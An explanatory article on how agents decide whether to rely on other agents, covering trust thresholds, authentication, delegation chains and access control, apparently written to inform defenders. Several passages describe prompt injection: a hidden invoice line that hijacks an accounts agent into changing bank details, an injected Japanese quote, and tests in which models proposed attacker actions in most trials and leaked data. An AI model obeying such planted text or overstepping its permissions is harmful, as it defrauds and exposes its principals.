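# Mistrust mechanisms for artificial agents in multi-agent systems

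## Trust, distrust and the decision to rely on another agent

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal. Many agents now exchange messages with other programs to negotiate prices, schedule appointments, ask for advice and hand over parts of a job. Some of the messages they receive are false or harmful. A mistrust mechanism is any part of a system that withholds or limits reliance on another agent until some condition is met. Examples include passwords, permissions, spam filters, reputation scores and an agent's own judgement of what it reads.

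A purchasing agent that restocks supplies for a small manufacturer receives messages from three agents it has never dealt with. A seller's agent offers a batch of printer toner for $900, payable in advance, which is $100 below the usual price. A product-review agent recommends that seller. A third agent, claiming to be the manufacturer's accounts department, instructs the purchasing agent to send the money to a new bank account. The purchasing agent would be relying on the seller's promise if it accepted the offer, on the reviewer's opinion if it followed the recommendation, and on the third agent's claim to authority if it obeyed the instruction.

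The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) applies the term to both closed teams that cooperate on one task and open systems whose members may have competing objectives. The purchasing agent works in an open system.

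Trust here means willingness to rely on another agent when its failure or deceit would do harm. Distrust means withholding or limiting reliance because the other agent may fail or deceive. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) instead defines trust as an agent's belief that another party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, even when it could get more by defecting. An agent can hold this belief without being willing to rely on the other party. For example, a purchasing agent may think a seller is probably honest and still be right to refuse to pay in advance, because the decision also depends on how much it would lose if it were wrong. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches both the other agent's reliability and the harm an error would cause.

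### Error, malice and compromise

A message can be false because of error or malice. *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Firozabadi, 1999) reports that Demolombe separated sincerity from credibility at a 1998 workshop. An agent is sincere if it believes what it tells others, and credible if its beliefs are true. The review agent might be sincere but in error because its records are two years old. If the seller secretly runs the review agent and the toner does not exist, the recommendation is malicious. It is then a deceptive signal, which is a message or action that benefits its sender by giving the receiver a false belief.

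Compromise is a separate case, in which an honest and competent agent has come under someone else's control. Agents that run on language models are vulnerable to it through prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide a line in an invoice instructing any AI that reads it to change the supplier's bank details. The manufacturer's real accounts agent reads the invoice, obeys, and passes the new account number to the purchasing agent under its own name.

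The right remedy depends on the reason for the distrust. Primiero and Kosolosky's *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness* gives the example of a bank server that receives login details. A birth date with a digit missing looks like a mistake, and the server can ask for it again. A correct birth date with a guessed password and a code from the wrong code generator looks like an attack, and the server should block the sender after a few such attempts. Neither response suits the accounts agent, whose owner needs to stop it and find the invoice. The agent's long record of honest messages is no reassurance, because whoever now controls it was not behind those messages.

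### What "mistrust" means in the literature

"Mistrust" and "distrust" are near synonyms in everyday English, but Marsh and Dibben (2005), in *Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust*, distinguished them and added "untrust" for the space between trusting and distrusting. Marsh, in *Can We See It?*, later restated the scheme on a scale from −1 to +1. Negative values are distrust, an active expectation that the other party will act against one's interests. Positive values are some degree of trust, but an agent cooperates only above the cooperation threshold. Untrust lies between zero and that threshold, where there is some trust but not enough for the matter at hand. For example, Marsh's partner trusts him enough to let him cook dinner, but not to let him operate on her brain.

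In this scheme, mistrust is a mistake that can occur anywhere on the scale. Someone who trusts a thief with a letter full of cash has mistrusted, as has someone who distrusts an honest man on sight. Primiero and Kosolosky distinguish the terms differently, tying mistrust to information that the receiver judges unintentionally false and distrust to information it judges intentionally false.

"Distrust" is used here in the broader sense given above, which covers both what Marsh and Dibben call distrust and what they call untrust, and "mistrust mechanism" does not imply a mistake. Their distinction between distrust and untrust is still useful. The purchasing agent has no evidence against the seller, but it has too little evidence in the seller's favour to spend $900. This is untrust, and many of the mechanisms for dealing with strangers exist for that situation.

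### The reliance threshold

Where should the threshold lie? The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the placing of trust as a bet. Let G be what the agent gains by relying on another that proves reliable, and L what it loses by relying on one that does not, both compared with not relying at all. Let p be the probability that the other is reliable. Relying then has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, and not relying has a value of zero. Relying is the better choice when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, and collecting the terms in p gives

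p > L / (G + L)

Coleman wrote the same condition in terms of odds: p / (1 − p) must exceed L / G.

For the toner, G is $100 and L is $900, so the threshold is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A seller that is 80% likely to deliver falls below it, and paying in advance would lose $100 on average (0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $900). If the seller accepts payment on delivery, the worst outcome is $25 of wasted handling. The threshold drops to 25/125, or 0.2, and relying on the same seller now gains $75 on average. A mistrust mechanism can therefore help by improving the estimate of p, as a reputation score does, or by reducing L so that a poor estimate does little harm, as a spending limit does. Penalties for cheating raise p itself by making other agents behave better.

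Of the three quantities, p is often the hardest to know. In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon, needing £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from an Amsterdam yard. The bank's manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract. The manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose and roughly how much future business it could gain, but not whether the shipowner would repay. Coleman concluded that information is useful when it moves the estimate of p well clear of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a reference that raises the purchasing agent's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 does not change its decision, and any money it spent on checking is wasted.

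Coleman states the rule for someone with no aversion to risk, and it covers a single decision, leaving out what a first order might teach the agent about later ones. A more serious problem is that the rule treats p and L as unrelated. That is reasonable for error, since a careless seller probably botches small and large orders at similar rates. But a dishonest seller can deliver twenty $20 orders and then disappear with the payment for a $20,000 one, so an estimate of p from the small orders is a poor guide to the large one. Ramchurn and colleagues note that in an open system such a seller may also return under a new identity and escape punishment.

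### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A mistrust mechanism can make two kinds of error. A false positive treats an honest agent or message as bad, and a false negative lets a bad one through. A purchasing agent that turns every stranger away avoids losing $900 to a dishonest one but also gives up the $100 it could save by dealing with an honest one. When the loss L is nine times the gain G, as it is here, one false negative costs as much as nine false positives.

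How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common lies are in the first place, the base rate. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 90% of lies and on 5% of honest messages, and that 2% of all messages are lies. Out of 1,000 messages:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest messages | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are for actual lies. The detector wrongly flags a small share of honest messages, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the lies. Catching every lie would raise the figure only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

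Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are genuine. Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop responding well before the share fell that low, citing studies of industrial plant operators that suggest most lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false.

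The 27% figure is less of a problem for a program, which does not get tired of alarms. After an alarm, the chance that the message is honest is still 73%. At G = 1 and L = 9 the agent needs 90% to rely on a message, so it should reject every flagged message, even though most of them are honest. Over the 1,000 messages it then gains a net 913 units (931 gained on honest messages, 18 lost on the two missed lies), compared with 800 if it had relied on everything. With L = 1 the threshold falls to 50%, and rejecting flagged messages yields 929 units, compared with 960 for relying on everything. Rejecting flagged messages is worthwhile only when the loss from a successful lie is more than about 2.7 times the gain from an honest message. Below that, the agent does better to accept flagged messages or to discount them, which means giving them less weight because their source or content is doubtful.

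These figures also assume that the base rate stays constant. If attackers learn that lying to purchasing agents is profitable, and lies rise to 20% of messages, 82% of the same detector's alarms will be correct, but ten times as many lies will get past it.

### Rules outside the agent and judgement inside it

The manufacturer's bank might refuse to send more than $500 a day on the purchasing agent's orders, whatever the agent believes about the seller. The agent might also decline to pay because it notices by itself that accounts departments seldom change bank details by an unannounced message. The bank's limit is an external mechanism, which the surrounding system enforces, while the agent's refusal comes from its own judgement. Ramchurn and colleagues draw a similar distinction between individual-level trust, an agent's beliefs about how honest its partners are, and system-level trust,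 where the rules of interaction force participants to be trustworthy. Falcone and Firozabadi observe that people in human societies rely both on their own reasoning and experience and on contracts, signatures and punishments for breaking agreements.

External enforcement has the advantage of still working when the agent makes a mistake. This matters a lot with prompt injection, because a language model judges a message by reading it, and text that persuades the model to pay may also persuade it that paying is safe. But somebody has to write the rule in advance, and the rule can block good decisions along with bad ones. A $500 payment limit that stops a $900 fraud also stops the agent from buying a $900 bargain. Protocols also solve only the problems they were designed to solve. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that in an open-outcry auction, bidders can tell that the auctioneer has not tampered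 with the bids because everyone hears them, but nothing makes the bidders reveal what the goods are worth to them.

Such rules don't cover much of what an agent needs to know. Cryptography can show that a message came from the seller, but as Falcone and Firozabadi remark, it has very little to do with whether information about a trading partner's finances is reliable. To judge that, the agent needs vigilance, the ability to accept good information from others and reject bad. At the 1998 workshop, Firozabadi and Jones argued that a lie succeeds only if the victim already takes the liar's message as sufficient evidence that its content is true. An agent that asks for more evidence can defeat a lie that no outside rule covers.

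External rules do not remove the need for trust either. Participants at the same workshop objected that people do not trust the agents they delegate to and only want the contract to protect them. Castelfranchi and Falcone replied that this is a more complicated kind of trust, because it also involves an authority and its power to control and punish. If the manufacturer worries less about its purchasing agent because of the $500 limit, it is relying on the bank to enforce the limit.

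### Origins

The external side of the subject comes largely from computer security, where designers have long assumed that some users are hostile. Axelsson dates automated intrusion detection to about 1980. Research on agents often started from the opposite assumption. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, gave a formal account of trust for programmers to build into an artificial agent. According to the call for papers for *Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies*, a workshop at Autonomous Agents '98, most agent models took secure and reliable communication for granted. In *Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies*, which announced another workshop in the series, Falcone (2000) wrote that most research still assumed full trust among agents, which practical applications rarely justify.

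Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) included the question of whether to trust another agent in a machine-learning research agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They focused on mixed motives, where agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. For example, a seller and a purchasing agent both want a sale but disagree about the price, so the seller has reason to tell the truth about some things and distort it about others. Under pure conflict, communication would collapse because neither side would want to hear any message the other wanted to send. Dafoe and colleagues asked whether agents can detect dishonesty and deception, and whether norms or institutions could protect communication instead. They also pointed to economic work on cheap talk, which consists of free, non-binding messages, and on costly signals, which deceptive senders cannot profitably imitate.

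Schroeder de Witt notes that modern agents often communicate in free-form language, while older distributed systems used rigidly defined formats, and wrote in 2025 that the trade-off between security and performance in free-form exchanges was still unknown.

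## Authentication: checking who sent a message

Authentication is checking that a message comes from its stated sender. One of the three strangers who contacted the manufacturer's purchasing agent claimed to be the manufacturer's accounts department and gave the agent a new bank account to pay into. If the real accounts department can prove its identity and the stranger cannot, the agent can refuse the instruction without judging how plausible it sounds.

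A shared password is the simplest way to prove who sent a message, but it works poorly for agents. An agent that deals with 1,000 sellers needs 1,000 passwords, and every seller has to store its copy safely. Because both sides know the password, neither can prove to an outsider which of them wrote a message. Public-key cryptography avoids both problems because the sender never shares its secret key.

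### Key pairs, challenges and signatures

The accounts agent starts by generating a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Singh and Sycara, in *Securing Multi Agent Societies*, describe how agents can use such a pair to identify each other by challenge and response:

1. The purchasing agent sends the accounts agent a random number.
2. The accounts agent transforms the number with its private key and returns the result.
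3. The purchasing agent applies the public key to the result. If it gets the original number back, the answer came from the holder of the private key.

The number has to be new each time, or an eavesdropper could record one answer and reuse it. Even then, an impostor could forward the challenge to the real accounts agent and pass the answer back. Signing each message stops the impostor from sending its own messages as the accounts agent, though it can still pass on the real agent's messages.

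To sign a message, the sender computes a hash of the message, a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the message changes. The sender then transforms the hash with its private key to produce the signature. The receiver applies the sender's public key to the signature and compares the result with its own hash of the message.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the numbers 3 and 33, and the private key 7. If the hash of "Pay account 1234" is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33, which is 16. The receiver computes the remainder when 16³ is divided by 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker changes the account number and the hash becomes 5, it no longer matches the 4 computed from the signature. To find the private key, the attacker would have to factor 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy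 here, but real keys use numbers of about 600 digits or more, which nobody is publicly known to have factored.

### Certificates, expiry and revocation

An impostor can also generate a key pair, call itself "Accounts" and send messages with valid signatures. The purchasing agent therefore needs to know whose key it is using. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name. In Singh and Sycara's design, an identity service inside the multi-agent system issues each agent a certificate with its unique name, its public key, the issuer's name and a period of validity. The receiver checks the issuer's signature, then the issuer's own certificate, and so on up to an authority it already trusts.

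Agents on the open web have no common identity service. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose using web addresses as identities instead. An agent's operator, the company that runs it, publishes the agent's public keys at a web address. The agent puts that address and a signature in each request, and the website fetches the keys and checks the signature. Because the address is the identity, websites can still recognize the agent after its operator replaces a key.

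Keys need replacing because thieves can steal them. Revocation, which means cancelling a key or certificate before it expires, works only if receivers learn of it. Meunier and Major define no revocation mechanism. An operator can remove a stolen key from its directory, but websites keep copies, for 24 hours in Meunier and Major's example. If a website fetched its copy at 11:59 and a thief took the key at noon, the website could accept the thief's requests until 11:59 the next day, even if the operator removed the key immediately.

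Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, prefer credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically. A thief who copies a one-hour credential has at most an hour to use it, and the issuer can check the agent's software and surroundings before each renewal. But an agent that cannot reach the issuer will soon be unable to identify itself. Meunier and Major address a similar risk for websites that look up keys in an operator's directory. If the directory loads but a key is missing, the website should stop accepting that key. If the directory fails to load, the website should keep using its saved copy, because otherwise one outage would cancel all of the operator's keys.

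### Replayed messages

A copy of a signed message is as valid as the original. If the accounts agent signs "Pay $900 to account 1234", an eavesdropper who resends the message may trigger a second payment without breaking any cryptography.

An expiry time limits how long the copy works, and Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. The minimum signature they propose covers the website's address but not the page or the content of the request. Until the signature expires, someone who intercepts the request can attach it to a different request to the same site. This may be tolerable for an agent that only reads public pages, but an agent placing a $900 order should also sign the page address and a hash of the order.

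Someone can still send the same order twice, even if the signature covers the whole order. To prevent this, the sender includes a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the receiver rejects any nonce it has already seen. If a seller has several servers, they need to share a record of the nonces they have seen, or two copies that arrive at different servers at the same moment could both be accepted.

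### One purchase by a delegated agent

So far the agent has only proved who it is. To buy something for somebody else it must also prove that it has permission. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, set out a sequence of checks for businesses that receive requests from customers' agents. Applied to the toner, with a few cryptographic details added, the purchase goes like this:

1. The manufacturer's office manager signs a permission to buy toner for up to $1,000 until 5 p.m. on Friday. The permission includes the purchasing agent's public key.
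2. The agent sends a seller a signed order for $900 with the permission attached.
3. The seller checks the operator's signature, and that the agent holds the key in the permission.
4. The seller checks that the permission covers this order and that it has neither expired nor been withdrawn.
5. The seller applies its own limits, and may ask the manager to confirm an unusual or irreversible order.
6. The seller fills the order and sends the manager a receipt, so that the manager can see and challenge what the agent did.

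Each check stops a different fraud:

| Fraud | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A stranger poses as the manufacturer's agent | The operator's signature |
| A thief copies the permission and presents it | Proof that the presenter holds the agent's key |
| A hijacked agent orders $5,000 of laptops | The scope of the permission |
| Someone uses the permission on Saturday | The expiry time |
| The agent buys after the manager changes her mind | The check for withdrawal |
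| An eavesdropper sends the order again | The nonce |
| The seller later claims that the order was for $1,000 | The signed order and the receipt |
| A hijacked agent buys $900 of toner that does not exist | None of these checks |

The permission includes the agent's key because anyone who obtains a credential without one can use it. Many services still identify programs by an API key, a long password that rarely changes. Kasselman and colleagues call API keys unsuitable for agents because anyone who copies one can use it and it does not identify its holder.

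An agent could exceed the $1,000 limit by sending a $900 order to each of two sellers, since each would find its own order within the limit. Someone who sees both orders, such as the payment provider, has to keep the running total. Enforcing such limits is part of access control.

Permission is harder to check when it passes through several agents. Suppose the purchasing agent gives a second agent authority to spend $300, and the second agent hires a third. The third agent should never be able to spend more than $300. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) is a proposal posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. It points out that often only the issuer of the permission enforces this limit, and that an outside seller cannot check it from the permission itself. The seller may also have no prior agreement with the organisation that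 issued the permission.

Records matter more as the chain of agents grows. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's software, each agent and each service to keep separate records with a shared identifier, so that the user could compare the request with what each agent passed on and find out which one was at fault. This would not help if the airline refused to record what happened, or if all the operators colluded.

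### Standards and deployment in late 2026

Most of the cryptography is decades old, and the newer work is mainly about agreeing how agents should use it. Kasselman and colleagues combine existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. One is OAuth, which the IETF describes as a way for users to give applications limited access to their resources without sharing long-term credentials. Another is WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), which covers how running programs identify themselves to each other. The WIMSE working group has since adopted their draft, and in September 2026 replaced it with its own version. Meunier and Major's proposal is also a working-group draft, and neither is a finished standard.

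*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups, meeting jointly at IETF 127 in November 2026, discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. For example, if a thousand companies run the same purchasing software and one copy is hijacked, a seller needs to recognise and block that copy without blocking the other 999.

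The same meeting included a session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), the project behind Kühlewind and Birkholz's flight example. The IETF had declined a request for a session in July, according to the document history of Kühlewind (2026), which has the same name as the project. The session was a Birds of a Feather, an early discussion of whether a topic deserves new work, so AUDIT is at a much earlier stage than the other two.

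Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also at the planning stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments on identification, permissions, record-keeping and defences against prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that still describes the project as planned.

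In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, agents find each other through "agent cards". Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and gives its web address. The publisher can sign the card so that other agents can detect a forged or altered copy, but signing is optional. A signature is not evidence that the agent has the skills it lists.

Payments are further along. Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with key pairs. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he asked for verifiable identity, a defined scope of authority, and a way for the person to withdraw that authority. He reported that Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports purchases by agents and that Visa's agent transactions had moved from pilots to real use within a year, but he said it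 was still unresolved how to confirm an agent's authority.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, compared the main payment protocols as of early 2026. It rated the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, as the most mature, with a live deployment. It described AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. By September, Shikiar listed AP2 among contributions "already in the market" but gave no figures for its use.

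There are few measurements of how many agent services lack authentication. IAMDevBox, a website for developers, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. It found that 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures don't show how many of the remaining 38% or so had no authentication. They also count published servers regardless of how much people use them. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited count, by the designers of one payment standard, of over $3 million in transactions between agents on a platform with no escrow or verification.

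### Stolen keys and hidden agents

Someone who steals an agent's private key can pass every check that depends on it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in protected hardware where possible, and forbid giving the language model access to them, so that a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal one. But an attacker who hijacks the agent may not need the key. In the earlier example of the poisoned invoice, the hijacked accounts agent wrote to the purchasing agent under its own name. If the program around the model signs whatever the model sends, that message will have a valid signature.

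Agents can also avoid identifying themselves. Loosemore points out that some cloud-based agents now sign their requests, while other agents run in a person's browser or on their phone. A shop dealing with one of these local agents may see the same account, cookies and device as when the customer is clicking. A valid login is therefore evidence that somebody controls the account, but not that a human made the request. Bot detectors sometimes classify a request correctly, but they cannot detect whether the customer gave permission for it.

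Loosemore's flowchart rejects agents that arrive without a signature. On its own, this rule could encourage agents to hide that they are software, since those that disclose this face checks that hidden ones avoid. To address this, Loosemore attaches spending caps, confirmations and ways to undo a transaction to the action itself, whoever appears to be taking it. Meunier and Major warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests have none.

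### Sybil attacks

Generating a key pair takes almost no effort, so one party can create many identities and pose as many agents. This is called a Sybil attack. Suppose the purchasing agent asks review agents about a seller and follows the majority. If five honest reviewers warn against the seller, the seller can generate six key pairs, pose as six satisfied customers and win the vote, and every signature will be valid.

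*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, a system might require every new agent to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary participant an hour of computing. A party with ten times the computing power can still create ten identities in that hour. If the system tests newcomers at different times, the same party can solve one puzzle after another and create as many identities as it likes.

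A central authority can help by making identities scarce. If it charges $50 for a certificate, six false reviewers cost $300, which is still worth paying to steal $900. Checking company registrations would be stronger, but would exclude small operators and anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous. Meunier and Major do not try to solve this problem. Their system is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. It does not stop an agent from dropping one address and setting up another, which is also a problem for reputation systems.

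### The authenticated liar

A valid certificate does not show that the toner seller has any toner. Singh and Sycara argued that verified certificates are not enough to establish trust, contrary to a common view. Two agents with certificates can be sure of each other's identity and can keep eavesdroppers out, but either may still lie or advertise a service it does not intend to provide. Meunier and Major also state explicitly that a valid signature is not evidence that an agent is harmless or has permission for what it asks. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity systems to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

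A signature from an unknown seller hardly changes p, the probability that the seller will deliver. If p was 0.5 before the purchasing agent checked the signature, it is still about 0.5 afterwards, below the reliance threshold of 0.9 for paying in advance. A signature from a seller with a long record is more useful because it ties that record to the message. The signature also makes a broken promise easier to prove, which may discourage the seller from breaking one. Singh and Sycara suggested that victims record the offender's name and that all agents then refuse to deal with the offender. This works only while the offender cannot easily get another name.

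### Traceability and privacy

The main argument for making agents traceable is that it helps assign responsibility. If an agent overspends or leaks a secret, Flanagan notes, knowing who took part and what authority each had would help decide who is liable. Some groups have excluded agents altogether. According to *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the minutes of a community group at the web standards body W3C, the group banned non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message could be attributed to a person.

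Flanagan objects that tracing an agent can mean tracing its user. A log of visits to airline websites reveals that somebody may be travelling, but an agent's instructions might also reveal that they have a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview that their employer does not know about. If several services receive the same identifier, they can combine their information about the user.

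Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that, in their proposal, the identifier that lets an auditor follow a flight booking from agent to agent also lets others track the user. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, encrypting the link between them so that only an auditor can read it, and logging a hash of a conversation instead of its text. The hash still reveals that a conversation took place at a certain time. Meunier and Major advise operators to tie keys to a company or role, not to an individual. Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group whether to adopt a proposal whose options range from pseudonymous keys to full certificates. A pseudonymous key lets a website recognise a returning agent without learning its name.

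These measures weaken the objection but also give up some protection. If each shop sees a different identifier for the buyer, the toner seller cannot look up how the buyer behaved elsewhere, and one buyer can more easily pose as several. How much this matters depends on the transaction. Flanagan observes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. For a $900 order with guaranteed payment, the seller probably needs only that confirmation, and the operator can keep the customer's name in case of a dispute. A bank would need the name before opening a line of credit.

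## Access control: limiting what another agent can see and do

Access control is the set of rules a system enforces on what each party may read or do. It reduces L, the loss from misplaced reliance. For example, a hijacked purchasing agent can place a validly signed order for toner that does not exist. Access control will not detect this, but it can prevent the agent from spending more than $1,000, reading the payroll or changing a supplier's bank details.

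### How a system decides a request

Suppose the purchasing agent asks to pay a seller $900 from the office-supplies account. The agent is the subject of the request, the account is the object, and paying $900 is the action. The policy is the set of rules on which subjects may take which actions on which objects. An enforcement point, which is software between the agent and the account, decides the request as follows:

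1. It authenticates the agent.
2. It looks up the policy for this agent and this account, which allows payments of up to $1,000 to approved suppliers.
3. It compares the request with the policy. The amount is within the limit, but the seller is not an approved supplier.
4. It refuses the payment and records the reason.

If the agent knows the bank password, it can log in directly and bypass the enforcement point, so only the enforcement point should hold the password. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement point for teams of agents and also recommends that the network block direct connections from agents to outside addresses.

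Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out design principles that apply here. One is to check every access and to be wary of reusing the results of earlier checks, since somebody may have withdrawn the permission in the meantime.

Another is denial by default, or refusing whatever the policy does not explicitly allow. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the manager forgets to add a good supplier to a list of approved ones, an order fails and someone soon complains. But if she keeps a list of banned suppliers and forgets one, the payment goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

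Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its current task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline's reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers the clerk can name, but cannot print the passenger list. A boarding clerk can print it, but only for the flights they handle.

Somebody still has to choose the right permissions. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran 45 attacks and 45 legitimate tasks through the same enforcement point under different policies. When the permissions fitted the tasks, every attack failed and every legitimate task succeeded. Adding one outside address "for convenience" let 30 of the attacks through, and leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

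### Access lists and capabilities

A system can store permissions with the object or with the agent. An access control list belongs to an object and names everyone who may use it. An agent holds a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it.

The choice between access lists and capabilities matters when agents hand work to each other. If a purchasing agent needs a helper to read one quote, someone who controls the access list must add the helper's name and remember to remove it afterwards. With capabilities, the purchasing agent can pass on a ticket for that quote alone. But a list makes it easy to see who can read a file, whereas tickets may have spread to agents the owner doesn't know about. Tran-Truong and colleagues deal with this by keeping a central table of all tickets, so the system can find and cancel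 them. Every access decision then depends on that table being available and correct.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To allow this, Tymshare had let the compiler write to any file in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records.

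Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The request came from the compiler, which had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, Tymshare and the user, which it had no way to keep apart. Checking whether the file name was in the compiler's own directory would not have helped, because a user might have a legitimate reason to put output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name, so that a user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output to it.

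An agent can be a confused deputy too. The purchasing agent is allowed to read a file containing the highest prices its principal will pay. A seller's agent asks for a copy of the order specification but gives the name of the price file. If the enforcement point checks only the purchasing agent's permissions, it lets the agent read the file and send it. The request fails if the seller's agent has to supply a capability for any file it asks for, because it has none for the price file.

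Capabilities help less when the deputy is a language model. The code of Hardy's compiler could fix in advance which capability to use for each task, but a language model chooses partly based on what it reads. A persuasive message may therefore lead the purchasing agent to use its own capability for the price file.

### A delegation chain in which permissions only narrow

Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent to buy toner. The purchasing agent asks a sourcing agent to collect quotes and buy sample cartridges. One quote is in Japanese, so the sourcing agent passes it to a translation agent. Under rules like those of Tran-Truong and colleagues, with a spending limit added, their permissions might be:

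| | Purchasing agent | Sourcing agent | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy toner | Collect quotes and samples | Translate one quote |
| Data | Order, price limit, quotes | Order, quotes | The Japanese quote |
| Actions | Read, send, pay, delegate | Read, send, pay, delegate | Read, send |
| Destinations | Sellers, bank, agents on this task | Sellers, bank, agents on this task | Sourcing agent |
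| Spending limit | $1,000 | $300 | $0 |
| Further delegations | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent can pass on some or all of the data, actions and destinations it is allowed, but cannot add to them, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall at every step. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of things the three agents may do, then P₂ ⊆ P₁ and P₃ ⊆ P₂, so P₃ ⊆ P₁. The translation agent can therefore do only what the manager authorised the purchasing agent to do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this for chains of any length, if an enforcement point checks every step.

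Suppose the Japanese quote contains a hidden instruction and the translation agent obeys it. The agent tries to send the price limit to an outside address, but it has no access to the price limit and may send only to the sourcing agent. It tries to create a helper that can make payments, but it may not delegate and cannot make payments itself. When the manager then cancels the purchase, all three agents lose their permissions, so the translation agent cannot keep using an old one. These limits don't stop the agent from mistranslating the price, because writing the translation is its job.

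The enforcement point has to check the whole chain of permissions. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), it works back from the last permission to the first, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the permission is no broader than the one it came from, and that it has not been cancelled. It never relies on the result of an earlier check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two existing kinds of capability token, Macaroons and Biscuit, as a natural fit for such chains because holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The checks can be fast, taking about 0.22 milliseconds per step in a system called cA2A, according to a technical report cited in *Access Control for Agentic AI*.

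Narrowing permissions does not limit their total or how an agent combines them. The sourcing agent could give $300 to each of three helpers, just as a buyer can split an order between sellers to get around a limit. An agent allowed to read a secret file and send messages can leak the file without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) therefore adds delegation budgets and limits on which types of action an agent may combine.

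Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their design on five office workflows, including email sorting and code review. They planted malicious instructions in material read by two small open models. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 trials and the other in 44, and the enforcement point blocked all of these actions. In longer conversations, where an agent could retry after a refusal, 38 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data without the enforcement point and nine leaked with it. All 45 legitimate tasks still succeeded.

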